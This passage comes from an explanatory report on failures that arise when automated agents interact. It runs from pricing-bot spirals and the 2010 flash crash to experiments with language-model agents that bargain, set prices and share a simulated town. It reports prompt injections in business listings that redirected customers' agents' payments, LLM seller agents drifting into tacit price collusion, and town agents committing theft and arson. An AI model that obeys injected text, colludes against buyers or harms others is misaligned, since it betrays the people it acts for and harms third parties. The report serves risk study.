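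In the advertising example, a developer would catch the failure by testing agent 1 against a ten-line script that always launches, which requires no access to anyone else's model. Testing agent 1 with agent 2 switched off would miss it.

### When would a sample of counterparties be enough?

Reid and colleagues (2026) describe a "joint evaluation gap", which exists when no single participant can evaluate the whole system that several organisations' agents form together. Each company sees too little of the others' agents to test them or simulate them accurately. The study's main remedy is for the companies to test their agents together. As a fallback, a company can build plausible counterparties, perhaps from copies of its own agent, and test against a range of them. Reid and colleagues consider this less valid because the result depends heavily on the company's assumptions. Copies seem a particularly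 poor substitute, because two copies of the buyer's agent would probably agree on what "delivery" means and the test would not reveal the late delivery of the servers.

Testing against a well-chosen sample of agents might be enough. Phone makers don't test a new phone against every other phone, and agents may be less varied than one would expect from the number of possible combinations. In Forter's shopping data, a single assistant placed 53% of agents' orders. A developer that tested its model against the ten most popular agents might cover most of the interactions its customers will have.

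This would work well for a failure like the late server deliveries, which involves two agents, happens often enough to show up in a few hundred runs, and does limited damage each time. If 300 negotiations with randomly chosen counterparties finish without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. That could still mean thousands of late deliveries across a million orders, but companies can tolerate those and correct the cause.

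The 300 negotiations have to involve a fair sample of counterparties. Running 30 against each of ten agents tells the developer a lot about those ten but much less about others. Even if none of the ten causes trouble, about a quarter of all counterparties could still be troublesome, by the same arithmetic. The sample also goes out of date whenever a rival retrains its model.

Tests against a sample of popular agents are a poor guide to how an agent will handle a counterparty that has sought it out. A fraudster looks for the agent's weakest point, so good average performance gives little protection. A developer can add hostile counterparties to its tests, but Akbir notes that an automated search for harmful partners will tend to find ones that never cooperate, while real counterparties mostly want a deal. Training against partners that never cooperate could easily produce an agent that trusts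 nobody.

This kind of testing is also weak at finding failures that are rare and very harmful, or that involve many agents. No practical number of two-agent tests would have shown 700 agents joining an attack. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends staged testing for these cases, in which an organisation starts with simulations and gradually increases the agents' exposure to real consequences, comparing several kinds of evidence along the way. This limits the damage from failures that earlier tests missed, but some of them will be found only once the agents are in use.

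Developers have published very little testing, even of the kind that is easy to run. In August 2026, Anderson found only two examples in system cards, the reports that developers issue with new models: some basic tests of group abilities for Anthropic's Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, a contest between agents that run competing businesses.

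## What do flash crashes and runaway pricing bots show?

Much of the evidence on interaction effects comes from software that is older and simpler than language models. Automated sellers and traders have interacted on open markets for more than fifteen years, sometimes with extreme results. In the best-documented cases, outsiders could work out roughly which program did what.

### The $23.7 million book about flies

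In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, profnath for $1,730,045.91 and bordeebook, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, for $2,198,177.95.

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes working out both sellers' pricing rules by repeatedly reloading the page. Once a day, profnath's software set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, making it slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook's software set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone placed an order. The extra 27% would then cover the cost and leave a profit.

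Each full round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684, an increase of about 27%. Starting from the prices that the laboratory first saw, the two rules give:

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| First sighting | $1.730 million | $2.198 million |
| 1 | $2.194 million | $2.788 million |
| 2 | $2.783 million | $3.537 million |
| 10 | $18.652 million | $23.699 million |

These figures fit Eisen's observations. He recorded a price of $3,536,675.57, which matches round 2 to within a dollar, and a peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, which matches round 10. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. The price at which the climb began is unknown. If it was $134.97, the climb took about 51 rounds, or seven weeks at one round a day, because ln(23,698,655.93 / 134.97) / ln(1.2684) is about 51.

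Either seller could have tested its rule against a rival with a fixed price of $100 and found nothing wrong. Profnath's rule would have set a steady price of $99.83, and bordeebook's a steady price of $127.06. When each seller bases its price on the other's, prices rise without limit if the product of the two factors is above 1 and shrink towards zero if it is below 1. Two sellers with profnath's rule would have undercut each other, lowering prices by about a third of a percent per round.

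Someone who had tested both rules separately could have predicted the spiral by multiplying their two factors. But each seller knew only its own factor, so from either seller's position, the spiral was an interaction effect. As Eisen points out, neither program had a sanity check on its prices, and a simple maximum price in either one would have ended the climb.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

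The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. In May 2010 one contract was worth about $50,000, and it traded only on an electronic exchange run by CME in Chicago. On 6 May its price collapsed and recovered within about half an hour.

Staff from two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their preliminary findings to 18 May and their full findings to 30 September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the central passages, which give this sequence:

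1. **A large sale begins.** At 2:32 p.m., in an already volatile market, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to offset the risk on shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however quickly that went.
2. **Fast traders absorb the first contracts.** High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, took some of them. Other firms bought E-minis and sold the equivalent shares or index funds, which carried the pressure into the stock market.
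3. **Buyers run out.** By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.
4. **The exchange pauses trading.** CME's system stopped all E-mini trades for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.
5. **Shares keep falling.** Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a price drops below a set level. The falls triggered these orders when hardly anyone was buying. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to where it had started.

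The 9% rule tied the program's selling rate to other programs' trading. Suppose traders exchange 20,000 contracts in a minute, and the program therefore aims to sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth and volume doubles, the program aims to sell 3,600, even though nobody new wants to hold the contracts. On the day of the crash, it sold about 2,700 a minute on average.

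American politicians quickly blamed algorithmic traders. Kirilenko and colleagues tested that claim with records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including the accounts on each side. They found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash as they had earlier in the week, while the slower market makers changed their behaviour. The two groups' combined net position never exceeded 6,000 contracts, which was small compared with a sale of 75,000. So the fast traders apparently didn't panic, but they had little room to take on more contracts.

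The fast traders were still not blameless, since they were also good at trading just ahead of price changes at slower traders' expense, both that day and on ordinary days. The paper is also not a fully independent check on the regulators' account, which drew partly on an early version of it.

Other researchers disagree about the seller's role. Kirilenko and colleagues mention the data firm Nanex's argument that the big seller never placed orders priced to execute immediately. If so, the seller's program was waiting for buyers and probably wasn't pushing the price down directly. Menkveld and Yueshen found instead that half the seller's orders were market orders, which execute at whatever price is available. They also suspect that the usual link between the E-mini's price and that of a fund tracking the same index broke down. Another group found warning signs in order patterns hours before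 the crash. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded from the official report that there was "no one culprit".

The finding about high-frequency traders is the most relevant here. Someone who studied their programs on 3, 4 and 5 May would have predicted their behavior on 6 May quite accurately, but would have had no reason to expect a crash. However, a reviewer looking at the selling program alone could have objected that it had no price limit. Both the missing limit and the thin market seem to have contributed to the crash.

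An essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, cites the crash as a precedent for trouble between AI agents and puts its cost at about $1 trillion. That figure overstates the lasting damage, because most prices had recovered by just after 3 p.m. The permanent losses fell mainly on people who sold near the bottom, and exchanges cancelled some of those trades.

### Knight Capital's bad release

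On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of American share trading, sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The cause lay entirely inside Knight, although to other traders this may have looked like another flash crash.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what happened. Knight accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying its findings. Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and didn't retest Power Peg afterwards.

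In July 2012 Knight wrote new code that reused Power Peg's "on" switch for something else. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers, and no second person checked. Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. When customers' orders arrived, the seven updated servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

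In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, so some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones. But the failure didn't depend on how any other company's software responded. One test order through the eighth server, in a simulator with nobody else connected, would probably have revealed it. Knight's failure was therefore an ordinary bug and, unlike the other examples, isn't evidence for interaction effects.

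### Do pauses and limits work?

Financial markets have two main automatic defences against these failures. A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone on an exchange. A pre-trade control checks one firm's orders before they reach the exchange.

CME's circuit breaker detects chains of stop-loss orders, in which each sale would lower the price enough to trigger the next. In 2010, if such a chain was about to move the E-mini by more than six index points, or a little over half a percent, the exchange stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then held an auction to set a starting price. The pause is meant to give buyers time to arrive before a temporary shortage of them causes further falls.

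On 6 May the price stabilised immediately after the pause. The big seller still had some 40,000 contracts left to sell, so the price can't have recovered just because the selling had ended. This is decent evidence that the pause helped, but it is only one event, and we can't observe what the price would have done without the pause. A joint SEC and CFTC advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, but warned that five seconds might be too short if important news broke at the same time.

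The pause applied only to the E-mini and didn't protect the markets connected to it. Individual shares hit their worst prices around the time of the pause and after it.

An SEC rule from November 2010 requires brokers to have pre-trade controls that block orders that look like mistakes or would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. The first case under the rule was against Knight, and the SEC (2013) announced that the firm would pay $12 million to settle it.

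Knight had some controls on orders before they reached SMARS, but nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring tool that showed senior staff the growing positions didn't display the limits or send alerts. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If they had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million within the first second.

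The argument for pre-trade controls is mostly about what would have happened if Knight had installed them properly. It is convincing for a runaway program like SMARS, but less so for the flash crash, where each of the big seller's orders could have been valid and within the firm's limits.

### Petrol stations that stopped undercutting each other

The failures above were obvious once anyone looked at the prices. Tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating, is much harder to see because the prices look normal.

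Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can arrive at it without anyone telling them to. Their simulations used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of scores. Each entry stands for one situation, such as "we both charged €1.60 last time", and one possible next price. After every round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score available next round)

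Here α sets how fast the program learns and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. The program usually picks the price with the highest score, but sometimes it picks one at random to explore.

Two pricing programs, each trying to maximise its own profit, can learn to punish price cuts. Suppose both earn 10 a round at a high price. One could undercut the other and earn 15 once, but if the other responds with a price war, both earn 5 for the next three rounds. The cut brings in an extra 5 and then costs 15, so a program that gives enough weight to the future learns not to make it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes these learned threats as Calvano and colleagues' central result. It also reviews simulations in which prices stay high for other reasons, such as programs exploring too little or being too similar to each other.

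One weakness of the simulations as a guide to real markets is that the programs learn slowly. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries, and the program has to try them repeatedly while its rival is also changing. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) estimates that this takes about a million steps and notes that German petrol stations change their prices about once an hour. At that rate, learning to collude would take 114 years. The paper turns to newer learning methods to get around this problem. Vendors also train commercial pricing software on past data, which gives it a head start.

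The other weakness matters more for programs from different developers. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained Q-learning programs to collude and then moved them into a test market. Collusion consistently broke down and didn't return with further rounds, because the programs had learned to fit the particular rivals they trained with. When the researchers restricted the programs' strategies, collusion survived the move. This suggests that separately trained programs may collude less than the original simulations imply, unless their designers have made similar choices.

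The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, couldn't see which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on that study, list the four measures in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*: how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to the weather. The study counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most in the summer of 2017.

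Stations that adopted the software might have differed from the others in ways that also affected their profits. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a proxy for encouragement from headquarters, because that encouragement doesn't depend on any one station's circumstances. This works only if headquarters didn't make other changes at the same time that affected margins.

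On this basis, adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase, which counts against the possibility that margins rose simply because the software predicted demand better. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put that increase at "almost 40 percent" compared with markets where none had. After adoption, stations in these markets were more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

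Other sources give lower figures. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites 28% for markets with two stations, and a webinar notice for a talk by Ershov from the marketing research institute MSI (2024) gives 30% for markets with two or three. "Almost 40 percent" is probably the best figure to use, because it comes from a summary of the version that the *Journal of Political Economy* accepted. The size of the increase in these small markets is uncertain, but in all versions it appeared when every competitor had adopted.

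This looks like a clear interaction effect, because a station owner who tried the software against a rival that had none would have seen little change in margins. It is much less clear whether the effect involved software from different developers. Clark and Ershov say that nobody directly observed which program each station used, and Harrington (2024) reports that many German stations bought theirs from a single vendor, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations shared a vendor, that vendor might have been able to find and fix the problem alone. Clark and Ershov call on competition authorities to take a census of pricing software, partly to settle this point.

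*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) studies outside companies whose programs write bids for competitors in electricity markets, and finds that a few such companies dominate. It argues that a shared provider turns common information into coordinated behaviour, even if no program has learned to make threats. It also describes direct evidence on algorithmic collusion as still scarce. The debate therefore relies heavily on the petrol study, which can't show what happens when rivals buy from different vendors.

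### What carries over to language-model agents

Systems that are acceptable individually can cause unacceptable results together, and this probably applies to language-model agents too, since nothing in the Amazon or petrol cases depended on sophisticated software. Two one-line rules were enough to cause a failure. But people understood these failures, and in some cases stopped them, partly because of conditions that language-model agents often lack.

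Fixed rules were one of these. Eisen worked out both sellers' formulas with a web browser in a few days because the formulas never changed. According to SIPRI's essay, older automated systems followed known rules, whereas an agent built on a language model can respond differently to the same input, for reasons that are hard to trace. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test pricing software in advance by simulating a rival's price cut and checking for retaliation. Testing a language-model agent this way would take many runs, which would have to be repeated after each change to its model or instructions. But a language-model agent in bordeebook's position might well have flagged a price of $2 million for a textbook, which a multiplication rule can't do.

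Language-model agents take seconds or longer over each message, which is slow compared with high-frequency trading, but the slower pace helps only if somebody is watching. The E-mini collapsed in 13 minutes and Knight's losses built up in 45, too fast for people to diagnose the problem. The book's price probably climbed for weeks, yet nobody at either seller seems to have looked.

The central exchange is harder to replace. CME could stop every E-mini trade because they all passed through its computers. A marketplace could do something similar for agents that deal with each other on its platform, but nobody can call a pause on the open web. It's also not obvious what should trigger one. An exchange can compare a price with its recent values, but a negotiation about servers and delivery dates has no single number to track in the same way.

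Pre-trade controls should transfer better, because a company can apply them to its own agent without anyone else's cooperation. The spending limits in AP2's mandates already work much like a broker's capital threshold. Such a limit would have stopped a shopping agent from buying the $23.7 million book, but it would not help when a group of sellers all set prices 10% too high.

The regulators' records were also unusually complete. For the E-mini, they showed every trade, the accounts on both sides, and the order of trades within each second. The official investigation still took almost five months, and researchers disputed the cause for years afterward. In Germany, stations' prices were public by law, so economists could detect the rise in margins without access to any company's software, but they could not identify the vendors. Deals between two companies' language-model agents usually leave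 no such public record, so an overcharge as large as the one found in German petrol could go unmeasured.

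## What happens when agents running different models bargain and trade?

Economists studying German petrol stations couldn't see which program set each price, but researchers who build their own markets choose the model behind every agent. Since 2024 they have had language models haggle, shop and set prices against each other. Only some of these experiments mix models from different developers, and two of the best known, from Microsoft and Anthropic, don't.

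### Weak models and bad matches

When two models bargain and one gets a poor deal, that model may be generally bad at bargaining, which its developer can discover by testing it against any competent opponent. The two models may also interact badly even though each does well against other opponents, a problem that appears only when those two models meet.

Four averages are enough to tell these apart. Suppose a strong model and a weak one each take turns as buyer and seller of a server, and three of the four combinations give these average prices:

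| | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong seller** | $500 | $540 |
| **Weak seller** | $470 | ? |

Swapping in the weak buyer raises the price from $500 to $540, and swapping in the weak seller instead lowers it to $470. If only the models' general ability matters, two weak agents should settle at 500 + 40 − 30 = $510. If they settle at $570, the extra $60 is a pairing effect, because it depends on which models meet. The test shows only that the effects of the two swaps don't sum to their combined effect, and it can't identify which of the four buyer-seller combinations is unusual.

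The pairing effect also combines the random errors of all four averages, which makes it about twice as uncertain as any one of them. A study therefore needs roughly four times as many negotiations to measure it as precisely as a single average.

### A market in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee's agent then traded on Slack with a $100 budget, and no human intervened until people met to swap the goods. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

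Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

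The employees didn't seem to notice. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if people chose at random.

Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that Opus saved buyers on the same item. Opus sellers might do especially well against Haiku buyers, but the gap could also reflect differences in the goods sold, since the two averages cover different items. Checking for a pairing effect would also require the average prices that Haiku sellers got from Haiku and Opus buyers.

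Anthropic trained both models and set up the agents on both sides, so it could run the whole test alone and retrain either model if it disliked the result.

### Haggling between developers

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) paired nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The models bargained over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, and at the lowest budget the right choice was to walk away.

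As a buyer, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases and OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the other seven models did so in less than 5%. As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B also accepted a price below cost 7.9% of the time. A signed spending limit like the one in AP2 would block a purchase over budget, but it wouldn't help with another failure, in which a seller asked for the buyer's budget, the buyer revealed it, and the two settled above the retail price.

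These failures mostly look like weaknesses of individual models. The developer of Qwen2.5-7B could find the model's budget problem by testing it against any stubborn seller, even a script that refuses every offer below a fixed price.

Zhu and colleagues tested deals between models of unequal ability, using DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model. Buyers got an average discount of 6.1% when DeepSeek-R1 was on both sides. The discount fell to 3.0% when GPT-3.5 bought from DeepSeek-R1 and rose to 17.4% when GPT-3.5 sold to it. If the two models' effects simply add up, two GPT-3.5 agents should settle on a discount of about 14.2%. The comparison doesn't include two GPT-3.5 agents, so it measures the effect of unequal ability between models from different developers, but not any additional effect of pairing those particular models.

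Zhu and colleagues also report that a GPT-3.5 seller earned 14% less than DeepSeek-R1. This figure warrants some caution because it comes from 39 products and budgets with an average price of about $1.4 million. A few expensive properties probably account for much of the difference.

All four averages come from Liang and Xu (2026), *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer can resell it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. The two have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and neither earns anything if they fail. The main comparison uses what were then the best models from three developers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini-3-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Each combination of seller and buyer played 240 times, and every negotiation between models from different developers ended in a deal. The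 table shows the buyer's share of the joint profit.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| **Gemini-3-Pro sells** | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| **Qwen3-Max sells** | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Most of the variation comes from each model's separate effect as a buyer or seller. Qwen concedes a lot as a seller, whoever is buying, and it is also a tough buyer. When it bargains with a copy of itself, the two tendencies combine to give the buyer 91.4%. Alibaba couldn't have distinguished these tendencies by testing Qwen only against itself, but a few hundred negotiations with either rival would have been enough.

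The table contains three two-by-two tests. For OpenAI and Google, we would expect from the other three averages that two Gemini agents would give the buyer 54.3 + 43.0 − 37.9 = 59.4%. They actually give 53.9%, a pairing effect of −5.5 points. The effect is 3.8 points for GPT and Qwen, and 5.1 points for Gemini and Qwen. Liang and Xu's test statistics imply a random error of roughly two to three points, so these effects may be real but are close to the limit of what the experiment can detect.

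Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini, both from OpenAI. The same calculation gives −7.7 points, a larger effect than any of the three between developers. Pairing effects may therefore depend little on who trained the models. Unlike the other three effects, this is one OpenAI could have found by testing only its own models.

Comparisons that ignore the opponent can mislead. Gemini kept 47.9% of the profit on average when selling to its two rivals, and GPT-5.2 kept 43.3%. Liang and Xu rank Gemini as the stronger model as both buyer and seller. But Gemini's average includes sales to GPT-5.2, the weakest buyer of the three, while GPT-5.2's average includes sales to Gemini instead. When both sold to the same buyer, GPT-5.2 did clearly better with one buyer, slightly better with another and about equally well with the third.

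The agents' instructions mattered more than which developer made their models. Each prompt specified how much both sides would lose by delaying. In negotiations between agents from different developers, buyers got 80.6% of the profit when delay hurt the seller much more, and 46.1% when it hurt the buyer much more. A company that knew its counterparty's model but not these instructions would still forecast the result poorly.

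### The first offer usually wins

Most bargaining experiments involve only two agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger market simulated at Microsoft, with 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves certain dishes and has outdoor seating. It searches a directory, messages restaurants, receives proposals from their agents and pays for one. A meal is worth nothing to the customer if even one required item or amenity is missing.

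The experiments covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, but each reported market used only one model. The study can therefore show how agents running the same model behave together, but not how agents running different models interact.

With an ideal search tool that returned the three best matches, several models came close to the best possible result for customers. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 65% with Anthropic's Sonnet 4 but by 4% with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

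Part of the reason may be that agents tended to accept whichever proposal arrived first. Bansal and colleagues report that this gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. According to *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's summary for general readers, GPT-4o chose the first proposal every time, Sonnet 4.5 chose it 93% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87%. The advantage was much smaller in one result from Bansal and colleagues' paper. When looking for building contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time, a ratio of about 4.5. These rates don't measure how much customers lost when agents took the earliest offer.

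The researchers then added manipulative content to some businesses' descriptions: fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about food poisoning at competitors, and two kinds of prompt injection. The injections redirected all payments to the businesses using them when customers' agents ran on GPT-4o or either of two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted everything except the stronger injection. In the paper, Microsoft groups GPT-4.1 with the resistant models, but in a caption in the summary it calls GPT-4.1 much more vulnerable than Gemini.

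A developer could find both problems without a second company's model. The manipulation tests need only fixed text, and three scripted proposals sent a few seconds apart would reveal the bias towards early offers. But nobody has measured how that bias might affect a market where agents run on different models. Restaurants whose agents used the fastest model might win most of the orders regardless of the quality of their food, and that model's developer would have no obvious reason to object.

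### Do sellers from different developers still collude?

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer asked whether language models arrive at high prices without any agreement, as simpler pricing programs can. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they claim to be the first to study this by experiment.

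*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment in which two GPT-4 agents, acting as sellers, set prices for 300 rounds with instructions to maximise long-run profit. They couldn't communicate, but they saw a record of recent prices and could leave themselves short notes from one round to the next. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far they rose. In their notes, the agents often expressed concern about starting a price war.

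Both sellers used the same model, which might have helped them settle on the same price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of making the sellers differ, mainly with DeepSeek-R1. Two sellers with long time horizons raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one seller pursued only short-term profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's prices. It was between 2% and 8% when one seller was a Q-learning program.

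Differences in goals, information or type of program weakened collusion, but a gap in capability had almost no effect. A large and a small version of the model reached prices 21% above the competitive level, with the large one leading and the small one following. These main tests didn't pair models from different developers.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents running different models as well as pairs running the same one. Each agent ran a firm and chose how much of several products to make. The two firms could collude by dividing the market, so that each specialised and did not compete with the other. A five-level scale rated this collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). When both agents ran the same model, the average score was 3.20 for xAI's Grok-4 Fast, 2.93 for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and 2.80 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

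Both firms have the same role here, so the two mixed cells of the two-by-two table become one. The pairing effect is the mixed score minus the average of the two same-model scores. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini scored 3.60 together, about 0.7 above the average of their same-model scores. The other two mixed pairs scored within 0.15 of their averages. With 15 runs per pair, the one large difference could be partly luck, but there is no sign that mixing developers prevented collusion.

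A written ban on collusion barely helped. Across all six pairs, the average score was 3.10 without the ban and 3.02 with it. An automated monitor that watched the firms' output and fined them lowered the average to 1.82. The monitor needed authority to fine both firms, but not access to either model's weights.

Lee's own experiment is the most detailed so far. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds, using the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek with their reasoning turned down as far as possible. The product cost 1.00 to supply. The competitive price was 1.33, and a monopolist would have charged 2.05. Lee ran 20 markets for each combination of models and scored them by profit, with 0 for the competitive level and 1 for the monopoly level. Markets with only Claude scored 0.79, only Gemini 0.72, only DeepSeek 0.24 and only GPT −0.15. GPT's score was negative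 because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying.

| Sellers | Mixed market | Average of the same-model markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

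Mixing models raised profits in some markets and lowered them in others. Simple pricing habits seem to explain this. Gemini started at exactly 3.00 in every market, and Claude at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 rounds as the sellers undercut each other, and then Gemini and Claude mostly stopped reacting. Prices started higher in markets with Gemini, so they tended to settle higher too.

Gemini's customers benefited least from this. In the markets it shared with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That small discount was enough for DeepSeek sellers to score 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini sellers. Once prices settled, Gemini sellers that were undercut lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time, so DeepSeek could keep its advantage.

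GPT, by contrast, kept adjusting its prices towards its rivals', and they responded, so prices became stable in only 11 of the 100 markets that included GPT, compared with 102 of the 120 without it.

The evidence for any single row of the table is fairly weak. None of the seven differences is statistically significant on Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons, though the market with all four models passes a secondary test. The result for Gemini and GPT changed direction between two batches that Lee ran a day apart. More capable models or different instructions might also produce quite different results.

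The differences in the table are also not all strictly interaction effects, because the average of two same-model markets isn't the best possible forecast. Someone who had recorded each model's opening price and its reactions to scripted rivals might have predicted that Gemini would pull prices up, just as someone with both sellers' formulas could have predicted the price of the book about flies. It is less clear whether such a forecast would also work for a market of all four models, because each seller reacts to three others at once.

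Any of the four developers could probably have run these markets, but they would find it harder to decide what to fix. OpenAI would have good reason to treat GPT's drifting prices as a defect, since they hurt both sellers and shoppers in a market with only GPT. But the same drift may help keep prices low when all four models compete. If OpenAI retrained GPT to keep its prices steady, its own tests could show an improvement while shoppers in the mixed market paid more.

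## What happens when agents running different models share a town, a codebase or a budget?

Agents that share a workspace keep affecting each other, sometimes for weeks, whereas a negotiation ends when the two sides agree or give up. One of the longest experiments with a shared workspace put models from four developers in a simulated town. Most of the other experiments gave every agent the same model, so they show how groups of agents fail but provide less evidence about the effects of mixing different models.

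### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a simulated town that the company Emergence AI ran for 15 days each in the spring of 2026. Each town had ten agents with set roles, such as conflict mediator or resource strategist. The agents needed credits to recharge their energy, and died if it ran out. They could pass laws or remove a resident by vote. They also had tools for punching, stealing and arson, acts labelled as crimes in the tools' descriptions.

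In each of four towns, all ten agents ran on the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5 Mini). The fifth town had three Gemini agents, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT.

| Town | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 |
| Grok | 183, in about four days | 0 |
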